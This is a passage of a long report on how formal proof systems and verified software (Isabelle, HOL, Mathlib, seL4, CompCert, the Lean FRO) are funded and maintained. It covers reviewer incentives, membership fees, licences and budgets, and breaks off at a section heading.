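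June Andronick, who runs the seL4 Foundation, had experience of this arrangement. In a reply to Paulson, Andronick (2025) wrote that it made starting easier but brought constraints, especially financial ones. The seL4 Foundation later planned to leave. In *seL4 Foundation Update*, Andronick wrote that its members also had to join the Linux Foundation, which put some of them off, and that there was a 9 per cent administration fee.

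A foundation could pay for servers and salaries, but Paulson thought Isabelle also needed a new host university. Munich and Cambridge had steadily supplied students and postdoctoral researchers, many of whom became key developers. Someone who has spent four years on a doctorate with Isabelle may keep repairing it for decades. Without a university to train such people, a foundation might find nobody qualified to hire.

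Isabelle's developers have so far kept releasing new versions, in March and December 2025 and in January 2026. *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026* (Makarius 2026) lists a third test version of the next release on 5 October. Stevens could still use a server in Munich when he tested his change in July. The archive's editors are also more spread out than its hardware was. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *About* page lists editors at universities in London, Munich, Innsbruck and Twente, and at companies.

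But the same few people still do much of the work. In January 2026 Wenzel needed an old Mac to test Isabelle on, and he reported in *The future of macos vs. macos_arm* (2026) that he had "invested 360 EUR" in a second-hand one. In May Paulson, more than a year into retirement, asked the developers' mailing list why builds kept failing.

### HOL4 and HOL Light

The HOL systems depend on even smaller groups. John Harrison wrote HOL Light in the 1990s and has remained its central developer while working at Intel and later at Amazon Web Services. Intel used it to verify floating-point arithmetic, and Amazon uses it to verify low-level cryptographic code. HOL4's long-standing maintainers include Michael Norrish, an academic in Australia, and Konrad Slind, who has worked for an aerospace company.

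The HOL systems take less work to maintain than Rocq or Isabelle. HOL Light's kernel is a few hundred lines long, and its logic has changed very little. HOL Light has proofs of 89 theorems on the list of 100, which suggests that a very small group can formalize a lot of mathematics.

An employer like Amazon can pay a maintainer better than most universities can. However, it pays for the proofs it needs, and HOL Light could lose its most experienced developer if that person changed jobs or the company changed strategy. A library of models for many industries couldn't rely on one maintainer in this way, because no single person would understand pumps, power lines and patients.

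### Permanent posts and project grants

Suppose a maintainer is paid from three-year grants and has an 80 per cent chance of winning each new one. That figure is invented, and it's generous for grants whose reviewers want new results. To stay for 30 years, the maintainer has to win nine grants in a row after the first, and the chance of that is 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent. A maintainer with a permanent post doesn't need to win grants to stay.

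Grants can also create maintenance work that they don't pay for. The European Research Council funded Paulson's ALEXANDRIA project at Cambridge from 2017 to 2023. Its researchers formalized a good deal of advanced mathematics and put much of it in the archive. The grant has ended, but every new release of Isabelle still has to work with those proofs. The *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* (2026) paid for a fellow to spend ten weeks working on AI assistants for Isabelle with researchers in Sheffield, Copenhagen and London. That may be long enough to build a useful prototype, but the fellow would barely have learned the system by the end.

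Academic funding can sustain this work for decades. Isabelle is 40 years old, and few companies maintain a product that long for users who pay nothing. Rocq, Isabelle and HOL have all outlasted many grants, and permanent academic posts were probably a large part of the reason. A professor with a permanent post can spend a month moving lemmas about polynomials without justifying it to a grant committee. However, looking only at these three systems makes academic funding seem more reliable than it is, since others, such as Edinburgh's LEGO and Eindhoven's Automath, are no longer under development.

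A system is at risk when the professor who maintains it retires. A university normally appoints a successor for their own research, and the successor may have no interest in the old system. Isabelle had two such professors at two universities, but they belonged to the same generation and left at about the same time. Inria is in a better position because it has several permanent researchers of different ages working on Rocq and can replace them one by one. But Rocq depends heavily on one public institute, much as the atomic data depended on NIST.

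### Competition from Lean

AI companies have mostly chosen Lean for their work on mathematical proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, wrote its proofs in Lean. This choice probably reinforces itself, because AI systems get better at writing Lean proofs when they have more of them to learn from, which gives newcomers more reason to start with Lean.

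The older systems' developers don't think Lean is better. Paulson considers it far behind Isabelle in automation, speed, readability and handling large projects, though he is not a neutral judge. Eberl ended his talk by reminding Lean's users that they were "not the only game in town", but he noted that Mathlib was catching up fast with the archive.

Some experts have moved. In 2023 Emilio Jesús Gallego Arias, a leading Rocq developer, gave his affiliation as a laboratory run by a Paris university, Inria and the French research agency CNRS. The author list of March 2026 places him at the Lean FRO. It places Jason Gross, another Rocq contributor, at Theorem, a company that applies AI to software verification. Two people are too few to show a trend, although even one departure is noticeable in a core team of twelve. Nobody seems to have measured how many contributors or how much money the older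 systems have lost to Lean.

The companies most likely to pay for Isabelle are those that already depend on it. A company with years of Isabelle proofs would have to redo them if it switched to Lean, while an AI company with no existing proofs can choose whichever system its models write best. This may explain why Amazon was pressing for a foundation at the start of 2025. When Eberl gave his talk later that year, he listed companies only as a possible source of money, and the developers had not yet decided what kind of organisation would receive it.

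## Career incentives for reviewing and maintaining formal libraries

Many people who could review for a formal library are still looking for a permanent post. Hiring committees count papers, so these people have good reason to write new proofs and leave reviewing to others.

### Ten spare hours

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher has ten spare hours this week. She can spend them formalising a new theorem, which may become a conference paper in a few months, or reviewing three colleagues' pull requests to Mathlib. The reviews would probably do more for the library, since three authors could continue their work and later users would have better definitions to build on. But reviewing would bring her no publications or citations, so she works on the theorem. If she then submits it to Mathlib, someone else has to find time to review it.

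Promotion rules also give researchers a reason to publish papers rather than review contributions to a formal library. In a 2019 study, McKiernan and colleagues examined promotion documents from universities in the United States and Canada. Documents from 40 per cent of the research-intensive universities mentioned the journal impact factor or a similar term. The impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Reviews of pull requests aren't published in journals, so researchers can't report an impact factor for them.

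Citations of Mathlib do little for the careers of the people who review and maintain it. *The Lean mathematical library*, the standard paper to cite, appeared under a collective name. The library grew from about 140,000 lines in 2020 to about 2 million by October 2025, according to a talk by Michael Rothgang, who described Mathlib's upkeep with Baanen and colleagues. More than nine tenths of the library is therefore newer than the paper.

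Van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis were already warning in 2020 that Mathlib's growth threatened to overwhelm its maintainers. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MathlibPR*, quote more recent figures from the Mathlib Initiative, which pays some of the reviewers. About 300 pull requests were waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks. A standard formula for queues gives a rough idea of the work involved:

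number waiting = arrivals per week × average wait in weeks

If the average wait is also two weeks, about 150 pull requests pass through the queue each week, counting those that return after a revision. Rothgang put the number of reviewers at 54, about half of them maintainers, so each would have to handle nearly three a week. That would take each reviewer the same ten hours as the postdoc, every week of the year. If the reviewers handled 10 per cent fewer pull requests than this, the queue would grow by 15 a week, or 780 in a year.

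### Which contributions get a review

The largest dataset on Mathlib's reviewing comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a wider study of human judgement. The dataset contains 37,249 closed pull requests, of which maintainers had merged 88 per cent. The merge rate varied a lot between groups.

| Pull requests to Mathlib | Share merged |
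|---|---|
| From members of the project | 94% |
| From outsiders | 28% |
| Routine upkeep | 94% |
| New features | 91% |
| Performance improvements | 61% |
| New features since 2025 adding at most 10 lines | 91% |
| New features since 2025 adding over 1,000 lines | 6.5% |

The gap between members and outsiders is probably smaller than it looks, because GitHub seems to base a person's status on their current record, so a newcomer whose first contribution succeeded may no longer count as an outsider. Size also matters less than the last row suggests. Only 92 of the new features were that large, and most were abandoned bulk imports. Among features under 1,000 lines, a randomly chosen rejected one was larger than a randomly chosen accepted one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if size made no difference.

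Maintainers rejected 985 of the new features submitted since 2025, and 504 of these closed without any review comments on the code. Of those, 30 per cent conflicted with other changes to the library, 29 per cent depended on another pull request, and 20 per cent were unfinished. Some would have failed anyway. But the library keeps changing, so conflicts become more likely the longer a pull request waits. A shortage of reviewers may therefore have caused some of the failures recorded as conflicts.

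Reviewers also choose what interests them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, told other contributors in a chat that while the community was moving Mathlib to Lean 4, he ignored nearly everything in the review queue that wasn't part of the move (Buzzard, 2023, *meta code reviewers*). When he looked again, he was delighted to find a colleague's pull request on presheaves of modules at the top, and reviewed it. He looked forward to "growing mathlib in the directions we like". It is reasonable for volunteers to choose this way, but a dull lemma may wait a long time for review. A snapshot of Mathlib's dashboard that Baanen and colleagues published shows a reorganisation of part of topology that had spent 75 days in review with nobody assigned to it.

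Studies of ordinary software point to similar causes. *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* (2018) summarises earlier work on 291 GitHub projects, in which delays depended mainly on the process, including whether a pull request had a specific reviewer. Other early research found that tests and small changes improved the chance of acceptance, but that social ties, such as the contributor following the decision-maker on GitHub, mattered more. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (2021) reports that whether contributors decided on their own pull requests explained over 30 per cent of the variance in decisions. Older evidence on the effect of size is mixed. According to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022), larger patches to the Linux kernel took longer to review but not to integrate, while a study of GitHub found that shorter pull requests were reviewed faster.

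More recent work suggests that newcomers are finding it harder to get their contributions accepted. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026), popular projects merged 53 per cent of newcomers' attempts at tasks labelled as suitable for beginners, but the rate fell from 61.9 per cent in the second year to 42.2 per cent in the fourth. Alam, Roy and colleagues examined 35,411 pull requests in scientific software for *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) and found that acceptance varied with the author's role in the project, among other factors. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) attributes a substantial share of stalled contributions to reviewers, or to reviewers and authors together. After a pull request stalled, reviewers engaged with the same contributor again only about 21 per cent of the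 time.

None of these studies can separate favouritism from experience, since people who know a project well also write better contributions. Either way, a newcomer's work usually takes longest to review because the reviewer has to explain the conventions as well as check the code. The benefit comes years later, if the newcomer stays and becomes a reviewer too.

### Papers, citations and prizes

One remedy is to make library work count as publication. The Archive of Formal Proofs does this for new entries, which an editor referees. The *Journal of Open Source Software* has published short papers about research software since 2016, after referees have examined the software itself. It also names the referees on the published paper, so they get some public credit. Both venues give people a reason to finish and document their work, but people don't get another paper for maintaining it for a second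 year or for moving a lemma to where it belongs. This may help explain why so few people besides Paulson move misplaced material in the Archive.

Citing a specific version of a library could credit the people who worked on that version, if its record listed reviewers as well as authors. Researchers would first have to change how they cite software. In a random sample of 90 biology articles, Howison and Bullard (2016) found that only 31 to 43 per cent of software mentions included a formal citation. People who cited a paper about the software were particularly bad at saying which version they had used. For a library of physical models, the version also matters for safety, because readers need it to know whether a proof used the old value for a pump's flow or the corrected one.

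Prizes reach very few people. The Association for Computing Machinery gave its 2013 Software System Award to nine people for Coq, nearly thirty years after work on the system began. Five years later, the developers were still short of people. An award like this may help someone with a distinguished career, but a postdoc can't plan a career around winning one.

### Named reviewers

Mathlib gives its trusted reviewers a title and lists their names on the Lean community's *Mathlib reviewers* page. Under the proposal the Lean community discussed for the role, candidates must have made good contributions and written constructive reviews of other people's. Maintainers serve renewable two-year terms, which they can list on a CV.

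Rothgang reported that reviewers had approved 1,659 of 4,986 merged pull requests before a maintainer made the final decision. The reviewer role takes some work off the maintainers, though nobody knows how many of these reviews the same people would have done without the title.

*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) provides the best general evidence on recognition. It combines 41 studies of why people contribute to open-source and similar projects. People who cared about their reputation tended to contribute more on platforms that displayed points, ranks or other marks of status, with a correlation of 0.35, but the correlation was zero on platforms that didn't. The effect is modest, explaining about 12 per cent of the variation in effort, and only three samples came from platforms without such a system. The studies measured hours, commits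 and similar contributions rather than reviewing specifically.

The danger of awarding points is that people will work for them. Omidmand and Nosratabadi cite a study in which users of an online knowledge exchange contributed more as they approached the next rank. They also cite earlier research in which incentives predicted the quantity of work better than its quality. If Mathlib ranked reviewers by the number of pull requests they approved, the easiest way to rise would be to approve short ones quickly. Its maintainers have already seen a mild version of this problem. Baanen and colleagues write that contributors tend to work on the kinds of technical debt measured in the weekly report, while other kinds go unnoticed, so the community keeps a separate list of problems that are hard to measure.

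### Whether to pay for reviews

Two journals have tested paying reviewers in experiments. In *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues describe a trial at a medical journal that alternated every two weeks between offering reviewers $250 and offering nothing. Of 414 invitations offering payment, 49.8 per cent led to a completed review, compared with 42.2 per cent of 301 unpaid ones. Paid reviews arrived about a day sooner, and editors saw no difference in quality.

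Paying reviewers produced more reviews, but each additional one was expensive. The journal paid $51,500 for 206 reviews. At the unpaid rate, the same invitations would have produced about 175, so each additional review cost roughly $1,650. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal* (Cotton et al.) estimates that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year. For Mathlib, paying $250 for each of 150 reviews a week would cost almost $2 million a year, and much of it would go to people who already review for free.

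In the other experiment, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) assigned 1,500 referees at an economics journal to different conditions. Cutting the deadline from six weeks to four made referees much faster at no cost. A $100 reward for meeting the shorter deadline saved about another eight days. The journal told a third group that it would publish their turnaround times. This had a smaller effect overall but worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to the money.

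The difference was much larger at the journal *Biology Open*. Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*, a summary of a news report in *Nature*, reports that paid reviews took 4.6 working days and unpaid ones took 38 days. But the comparison doesn't seem to have been randomised, and the journal may have chosen paid reviewers who could work quickly.

Critics of payment worry that volunteers will stop once they see others being paid. This worry has some basis, since an experiment from 2000 found that payment reduced volunteers' effort. But Chetty and colleagues found that once payments stopped, referees who had been paid were no slower than those who never had been. Omidmand and Nosratabadi also found no sign that money drives out enjoyment, and people with more of one tended to report more of the other. They point out that firms may hire volunteers who already enjoy the work, so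 this finding doesn't show what happens to a particular person when pay begins. The finding also doesn't cover unpaid colleagues, who may be the ones to leave.

Small donations are a weaker alternative. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) surveyed maintainers who use GitHub's sponsorship feature. Half said that sponsorship motivated them fully or a great deal, but only about a fifth were satisfied with the amount. In the studies that Omidmand and Nosratabadi combined, actual payment had a correlation of 0.34 with effort, twice the correlation for expecting or wanting money. They suggest that pay works mainly by giving people time. If so, a library would do better to buy a day a week of someone's time from their university than to pay the same person for each review.

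### Permanent posts and reforms of assessment

Universities employ research software engineers mainly to write and maintain software. The job title dates from 2012, and Britain has a professional society for them. Nobody seems to have counted how many have permanent posts, but the number working on formal libraries is probably very small, since even Inria's Coq team had only one permanent engineer in 2019. An engineer in such a post can keep the tests running and repair proofs after each new release without worrying about publications. Reviewing a definition in algebraic geometry is harder to delegate, because the reviewer must know the mathematics.

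The alternative is to change what committees count. The 2013 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment asks institutions to consider software and datasets as well as papers. A 2022 European agreement commits its signatories to rely mainly on qualitative judgement and to recognise more kinds of contribution. Both would help our postdoc if a committee applied them to her reviews. But signing is easy, and no study appears to have shown that it leads people at those institutions to do more reviewing.

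### What to reward when the computer checks the proofs

Giving credit for volume is an unusual problem for a formal library because anyone can produce large numbers of correct lemmas that nobody needs, and the kernel will accept them all. Reviewers' contributions are harder to count. Xie and colleagues turned Mathlib's guidelines into eight criteria, including naming, readable proofs and whether a more general result would be better. For 3,687 of the 11,409 accepted pull requests in their data, they found an earlier version that compiled but that the author later revised. Reviewers may not have asked for every revision, but these figures give some idea of how much work remains after a proof is correct.

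Definitions matter most in models of the physical world. Someone could define a water tank's overflow as a level above 1,000 litres at one of the controller's readings. If the pump is strong enough, the level could pass 1,000 litres and fall again between two readings, so a proof that the tank never overflows could be valid under this definition even though the tank does overflow. A reviewer who notices this has done more for safety than whoever wrote the proof, but may have left only a two-line comment.

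Counting comments would be a poor way to reward reviewers, but a hiring committee could read a few of them. Anyone can look up who reviewed a pull request to Mathlib and what they said, whereas journal referees usually work in confidence. The maintainers could write a letter for a candidate that points to her five best reviews and explains what problem each one prevented. The letter would take an hour or two to write and would be hard to fake, but it would only help if the committee read it.

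Assigning each pull request to a named reviewer with a deadline is also cheap. Mathlib has begun assigning reviewers automatically by expertise and capacity, and Rothgang reports that this keeps everyone from assuming someone else will do the review. It has also revealed which subjects lack reviewers, and a library could spend its money on those first. Volunteers will probably keep reviewing presheaves of modules because they enjoy the subject. A library of pump and valve models may have few enthusiasts, and its engineers could earn consultancy fees for the same hours, so it would probably have to pay for a larger share of its reviewing than Mathlib does.

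## How seL4 and CompCert pay for their upkeep

A library that has to pay its reviewers needs a regular income, and two well-known verified artifacts get theirs in different ways. A verified artifact comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated specification. The operating-system kernel seL4 is free for anyone to use, and membership fees and sponsors' contracts pay its developers. The C compiler CompCert is free only for research, teaching and evaluation, and a German company sells licences for commercial use.

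### What the two proofs establish

An operating system's kernel, which is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel, controls the processor and decides which program may use which part of memory. If one chip runs both the water tank's controller and a web page that displays the water level, an attacker who took over the web page might exploit a bug in an ordinary kernel to overwrite the controller's readings.

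seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, and its developers have proved in Isabelle that its C code does only what its specification allows. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes two further layers of proof. One shows that the specification keeps programs apart unless they have permission to communicate. The other shows that the compiled machine code matches the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

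CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy began developing at Inria in 2005. He proved its main theorem in Rocq: if a C program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, the machine code behaves in a way that this meaning allows. The theorem rules out a compiler error that changes "at least 950 litres" to "more than 950 litres". But if a programmer types 9,500 by mistake, CompCert will translate the mistake faithfully.

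In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found wrong translations in every other compiler they tried, but none in the verified part of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

### Why a finished proof needs upkeep

seL4's developers completed its main proof on 29 July 2009. It took them 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,500 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, and Heiser thinks that only a highly reusable product can justify so much effort.

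A proof covers one version of the code. Suppose an engineer changes the tank's controller to read the level every 20 seconds instead of every 10. A tank just below 950 litres could then gain 60 litres before the next reading and overflow. As with the stronger pump, the old proof would no longer apply. So seL4's servers rerun the proofs whenever someone changes the code.

seL4's largest new feature, called MCS, shows how long the repairs can take. It gives each program a limited budget of processor time, so that critical and less critical programs can share a processor. McInerney (2024), in *seL4 verification*, explains why the feature was hard to verify even though it added only about 15 per cent to the code.

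One short loop was hard to verify. The kernel stores a program's budget as a list of time slots, and the first slot must last at least twice the kernel's worst-case running time. If it is too short, the kernel merges it with the next slot and checks again. Suppose the minimum is 20 microseconds and the slots are 8, 7 and 9 (invented figures). The first merger gives 15 and the second gives 24, so the loop stops. But if the whole budget were only 15 microseconds, merging could never reach the minimum. The verifiers therefore had to prove that every program's budget meets the minimum, whatever the rest of the kernel does.

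New hardware also creates work. seL4 runs on several processor families, each with different options, and by 2024 its developers had verified 18 of 32 configurations. On 64-bit Arm processors, some data can stay in the registers when the processor switches from one program to another. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the team extending the security proofs to these processors needed new techniques to handle this.

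A result can become unusable even if the code stays the same. In 2011, researchers calculated an upper limit on how long seL4 could take to respond, which matters in systems such as car brakes. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports that by about 2017 nobody could reproduce the analysis. The tool behind it had no maintainer, and reliable timings for the processor's instructions were no longer available. Sillitoe's team is rebuilding the analysis for a different processor. Their first result, about 21 million processor cycles, is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it uses placeholder timings.

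Someone also has to check what the proofs assume. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a bug that let a program with certain permissions crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors. Every earlier version had the bug, including verified ones, because the proofs assume the operations involved work correctly. The next release again focused on code outside the proofs, and *seL4 News* thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems.

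### How seL4 lost its public employer

Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, worked at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian research centre. In 2015 CSIRO, the national science agency, absorbed NICTA into a unit called Data61. Data61 established the seL4 Foundation under the Linux Foundation in April 2020. The Linux Foundation (2020) described it as a neutral organisation for funding and steering seL4. CSIRO (2020) listed six founding members: Data61, the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and four companies.

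About a year later, CSIRO decided to dismantle the group and put more money into artificial intelligence. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* quotes a spokesperson who called the field mature and "now well supported outside the organisation". The foundation was only a year old, and the budget from the seL4 Foundation (2021) lists its membership income for 2020–21 as $16,380. The foundation was meant to secure seL4's future, but it may also have made it easier for CSIRO to leave by giving it an outside body to point to.

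CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, told a Senate committee that because seL4 was open source, it was hard to see how Australia could build an industry on it. American defence projects and Chinese carmakers could use the kernel without paying Australia, which is a free rider problem between countries. Gernot Heiser, who founded the group behind seL4, replied in microkerneldude's *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021) that seL4 had already produced several new companies and helped protect Australian infrastructure. CSIRO had also promised its partners that it would complete their projects, and according to Heiser nobody else at CSIRO knew the technology well enough to do so.

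UNSW rescued the group of about a dozen people with six months of funding. Heiser said in iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* that more than half of the team had already gone in the previous 12 months. June Andronick, Gerwin Klein and other leaders of the verification work founded Proofcraft, which sells support and verification. In November 2021 Heiser wrote in *Dishonest and Contradictory*, on his blog microkerneldude, that he had been working 60-hour weeks to undo the damage.

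seL4's code and proofs had been open source since 2014, so they were never in danger of being lost. Keeping the people who understood them was much harder, as it was for NIST with its atomic spectroscopists.

### What a small firm pays to belong

The seL4 Foundation completed its move out of the Linux Foundation in late 2025. It is now a Swiss association called seL4 International, though it still uses the seL4 Foundation name. It left mainly because its members also had to pay to belong to the Linux Foundation, and few had any other reason to join.

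The fee paper from seL4 International (2026) shows the difference for an example company with 50 employees. The dollar figures use the June 2025 exchange rate.

| Yearly payment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| To the Linux Foundation | $5,000 | $0 |
| To the seL4 body | $3,000 | 4,000 Swiss francs ($4,912) |
| Total cost to the firm | $8,000 | $4,912 |
| Left for seL4 after the 9% administration charge | $2,730 | $4,912 |

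The firm used to pay $8,000, of which only about a third reached seL4. It now pays 39 per cent less, and seL4 receives 80 per cent more. However, seL4 International must now pay for services that the Linux Foundation used to provide, and it expects the extra income to cover them.

Firms with up to 20 employees pay a new rate of 2,500 francs. Premium members pay 100,000 francs, slightly more than before, and get a guaranteed seat on the board, while the ordinary paying members together elect one representative. Nonprofits, open-source projects and government bodies can join for free but can't vote.

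Membership fees mostly fund work that benefits everyone, since non-members get the same code and proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *Become a Member* lists the testing of every change, new releases, the website and expert help on public mailing lists. Members also get discounts on events, and some can become endorsed service providers, to whom the foundation refers potential customers. These extras, which are the members-only kind Olson described, are probably worth more to a consultancy than to a carmaker that only wants to use the kernel.

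### Who pays for seL4's proofs

Membership income grew quickly after 2021, reaching about $337,000 in 2024 according to the budget of the seL4 Foundation (2024). It then fell by a quarter. The seL4 Foundation's *DRAFT Minutes of the 14th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2025) put it at $250,250 for 2025, against an earlier forecast of $359,450. That is exactly $275,000 less a 9 per cent charge, so members presumably paid $275,000. The foundation would have needed 92 small firms to raise that sum from small firms alone.

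New members don't always bring in money. In 2026 the foundation announced five new members, including the Australian National University and a German research institute, but three of the five joined in the free category. One of the three, the nonprofit Riverside Research, had bought a company that was a founding member.

The foundation planned to spend $453,600 in 2025:

| Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|
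| Two contracts for technical and community support | $200,000 |
| Chief executive, coordinator and a reserve for leadership | $138,600 |
| Annual conference | $90,000 |
| Servers, test hardware and mail | $20,000 |
| Contingency | $5,000 |

Membership fees and conference income came to $298,689, so the foundation took about $155,000 from its savings. The 2026 budget is designed only to use up the money still held at the Linux Foundation and doesn't include the Swiss association's own fees.

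The seL4 Foundation's membership fees wouldn't pay for much verification. If an expert costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the original 11 person-years of verification would cost $2.2 million, or nearly nine years of fees at the 2025 level. The foundation has paid for smaller pieces of work, such as reviving the software that compares the compiled kernel with its C code.

Larger proofs need a sponsor. The seL4 Foundation funded the start of the MCS proof, and a donation from one member, XCalibyte, paid for a framework covering about 500 C functions. In *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, the foundation then asked for more money to finish the proof. DARPA, the US defence research agency, supported later work. Proofcraft completed the proof for one family of processors in 2026, although the developers had once planned to start it in late 2020. Users could run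 MCS during those years, but without a proof.

Governments now pay for much of the rest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre funded work on 64-bit Arm, and Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency is paying to verify a multicore version of seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

Work that no sponsor needs can wait indefinitely. In 2022 Proofcraft listed the security proofs for MCS and the verification of MCS on Intel-type processors among the tasks that needed funding, and neither has a date on the current roadmap. A sponsor would also have to find qualified people, and there are few outside UNSW and Proofcraft.

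### CompCert's two licences

Anyone can download CompCert's source code and proofs, but the standard licence prohibits commercial use. A company that wants to compile its brake software with CompCert has to buy a licence from AbsInt, a firm in Saarbrücken that makes analysis tools for safety-critical software. AbsInt also offers support and help with certification. The copyright notice names both Inria and AbsInt.

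CompCert avoids the free rider problem by excluding companies that don't pay, which makes it close to a club good. It suits customers who already have to pay to show a regulator that their compiler is reliable. The engine maker MTU, for example, has used CompCert for the control software of emergency generators in nuclear power stations.

It is less clear how much of the money reaches the researchers, because neither Inria nor AbsInt seems to publish sales figures or the terms on which they share the income. The project also gets some help in kind from AbsInt's engineers, who work on the compiler. But Leroy has a public salary, first from Inria and since 2018 from the Collège de France. Licence sales have therefore never had to support the whole team, so CompCert is not evidence that they could.

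Because of this restriction, a company can't build CompCert into a free product for its own customers, and a start-up can't experiment commercially without first negotiating with AbsInt. Outside contributors also have to let Inria and AbsInt sell their work, which may put off people who would willingly contribute to an open project. Researchers in Grenoble maintain their own version of CompCert with extra optimisations and support for another processor. They might have kept it separate under any licence, since merging it would have left the main developers to maintain the added proofs.

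Some parts of CompCert, including its formal definition of much of the C language, also have an open-source licence. Other projects can therefore build on the definition for free, even though companies have to pay for the compiler. Researchers at Princeton, for example, use the definition in a separate system for proving that C programs are correct.

### Income, speed and key people

CompCert's customers have a stronger reason to keep paying than seL4 Foundation members do, because they would lose the right to use the compiler commercially if they stopped. A company that leaves the Foundation can keep selling cars that use seL4, so the fee is easy to cut in a bad year. But openness probably helps seL4 attract government sponsors. The British agency's money paid for proofs that German and American users can also rely on, which is easier to defend than a subsidy for one company's product.

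Release counts don't show which project maintains its software faster, because a kernel that has to support new circuit boards needs more releases than a compiler for a language that changes slowly. seL4 had four major releases between late 2025 and the end of 2026, while CompCert has usually had one or two a year. The time from a bug report to a repaired proof would be a fairer measure, but nobody seems to have published it for either project.

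Both depend on a few people who have been involved since the early years. seL4's technical steering committee has several members, and the project says on bestpractices.dev that all of them can keep it running if one person leaves. Here, keeping it running means accepting changes and publishing releases within a week, which is much easier than replacing someone who has worked on the proofs since 2009. Heiser, Andronick and Klein were the only directors at seL4 International's first board meeting. According to the board minutes, each has a conflict of interest over contracts that could go to UNSW, Proofcraft or Andronick.

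Leroy has led CompCert from the beginning and wrote much of it, so his departure would be a serious loss. AbsInt would still have paying customers and its own engineers, which would give it a strong reason to find a successor. No single company plays that role for seL4, but its expertise is spread over a university and a firm, and the project has already survived the loss of its developers' main employer.

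### Whether this could pay for a broad library

Each project sells assurance about one product, and its buyers know exactly what they are getting. A carmaker needs one kernel to isolate all of its programs, but it would not use most of a library that covers pumps, power lines and patients. Funding for such a library would probably go to the few models with rich users. Even seL4, which has fewer than 12,000 lines of code, has proofs that have gone years without a sponsor.

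The technical work might at least be easier to divide. Heiser cites research showing that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, one specification of size 100 takes 10,000 units of effort, while 100 separate ones of size 1 take 100. Heiser calls this kind of saving highly optimistic, because the parts also have to fit together. If each of the 4,950 possible pairs took one unit to check, the total would rise to 5,050. Most pairs would never be used together in a real system, so a library could check only the combinations that customers needed, and those customers could pay for the checks.

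The library could arrange this along the lines of CompCert's second licence, keeping its definitions and models open while companies sold certified tools or tested combinations based on them. The companies would have to return part of their revenue to the shared files. At 5 per cent of sales, they would need to sell £8 million a year to cover the £400,000 of upkeep in the earlier example. AbsInt and Proofcraft had a finished, proven product to sell from the start, whereas the library would have to pay reviewers for years before anyone could certify much with it.

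Demand for such products also depends on regulators. Andronick has persuaded the drafters of a European standard for operating systems to include formal verification as a way of meeting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027. The standard isn't final yet. The organisers of a panel at the 2026 seL4 conference described a deadlock in which authorities won't require the technology until it matures, and investors are waiting for that requirement. A library of physical models would face the same deadlock with less evidence of maturity than seL4, which already runs in mass-produced electric cars.

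## The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative

Lean and Mathlib have paid staff mainly because a few philanthropists gave several million dollars each. Their money supports two organisations. The Lean Focused Research Organization, or Lean FRO, employs engineers to develop the Lean proof assistant. The Mathlib Initiative employs people to help volunteers review contributions to the library. The Lean FRO is due to disband in 2028, but Lean will still need engineers after that.

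### What a focused research organization is for

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit team funded for a fixed term, usually five years, to build one research tool or dataset. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the model in a 2020 policy memo. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview with the Federation of American Scientists, they say it suits research tools that need more people and closer coordination than a university can easily arrange, because academics advance through their individual results. These tools may also not be profitable enough to attract investors. Science agencies could fund them, but usually fund research that tests a hypothesis and leads to publications.

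An FRO hires scientists, engineers and managers to work on one system together, much like a start-up. By Marblestone's test, a project probably doesn't need an FRO if an existing institution could do the job with more money.

Marblestone runs Convergent Research, a nonprofit that helps design FROs, finds donors for them and acts as their parent organisation. By late 2025 it had launched ten, in fields including brain mapping and ocean carbon, and had raised almost $400 million since 2021, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. That would average about $40 million per FRO if Convergent kept nothing for its own costs. The Lean FRO has probably cost less than the average because it needs no laboratory.

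The founders originally recommended that donors commit five years of funding up front, and that the FRO then close or turn into something else. Rodriques now regards this as a guideline and accepts that some missions need three years or seven. A fixed term makes sense for a dataset, such as another FRO's map of how drugs interact with their targets in the body, because scientists can keep using it after the team leaves. But Lean and Mathlib need constant upkeep and would deteriorate quickly without their engineers.

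### How Lean got a paid team

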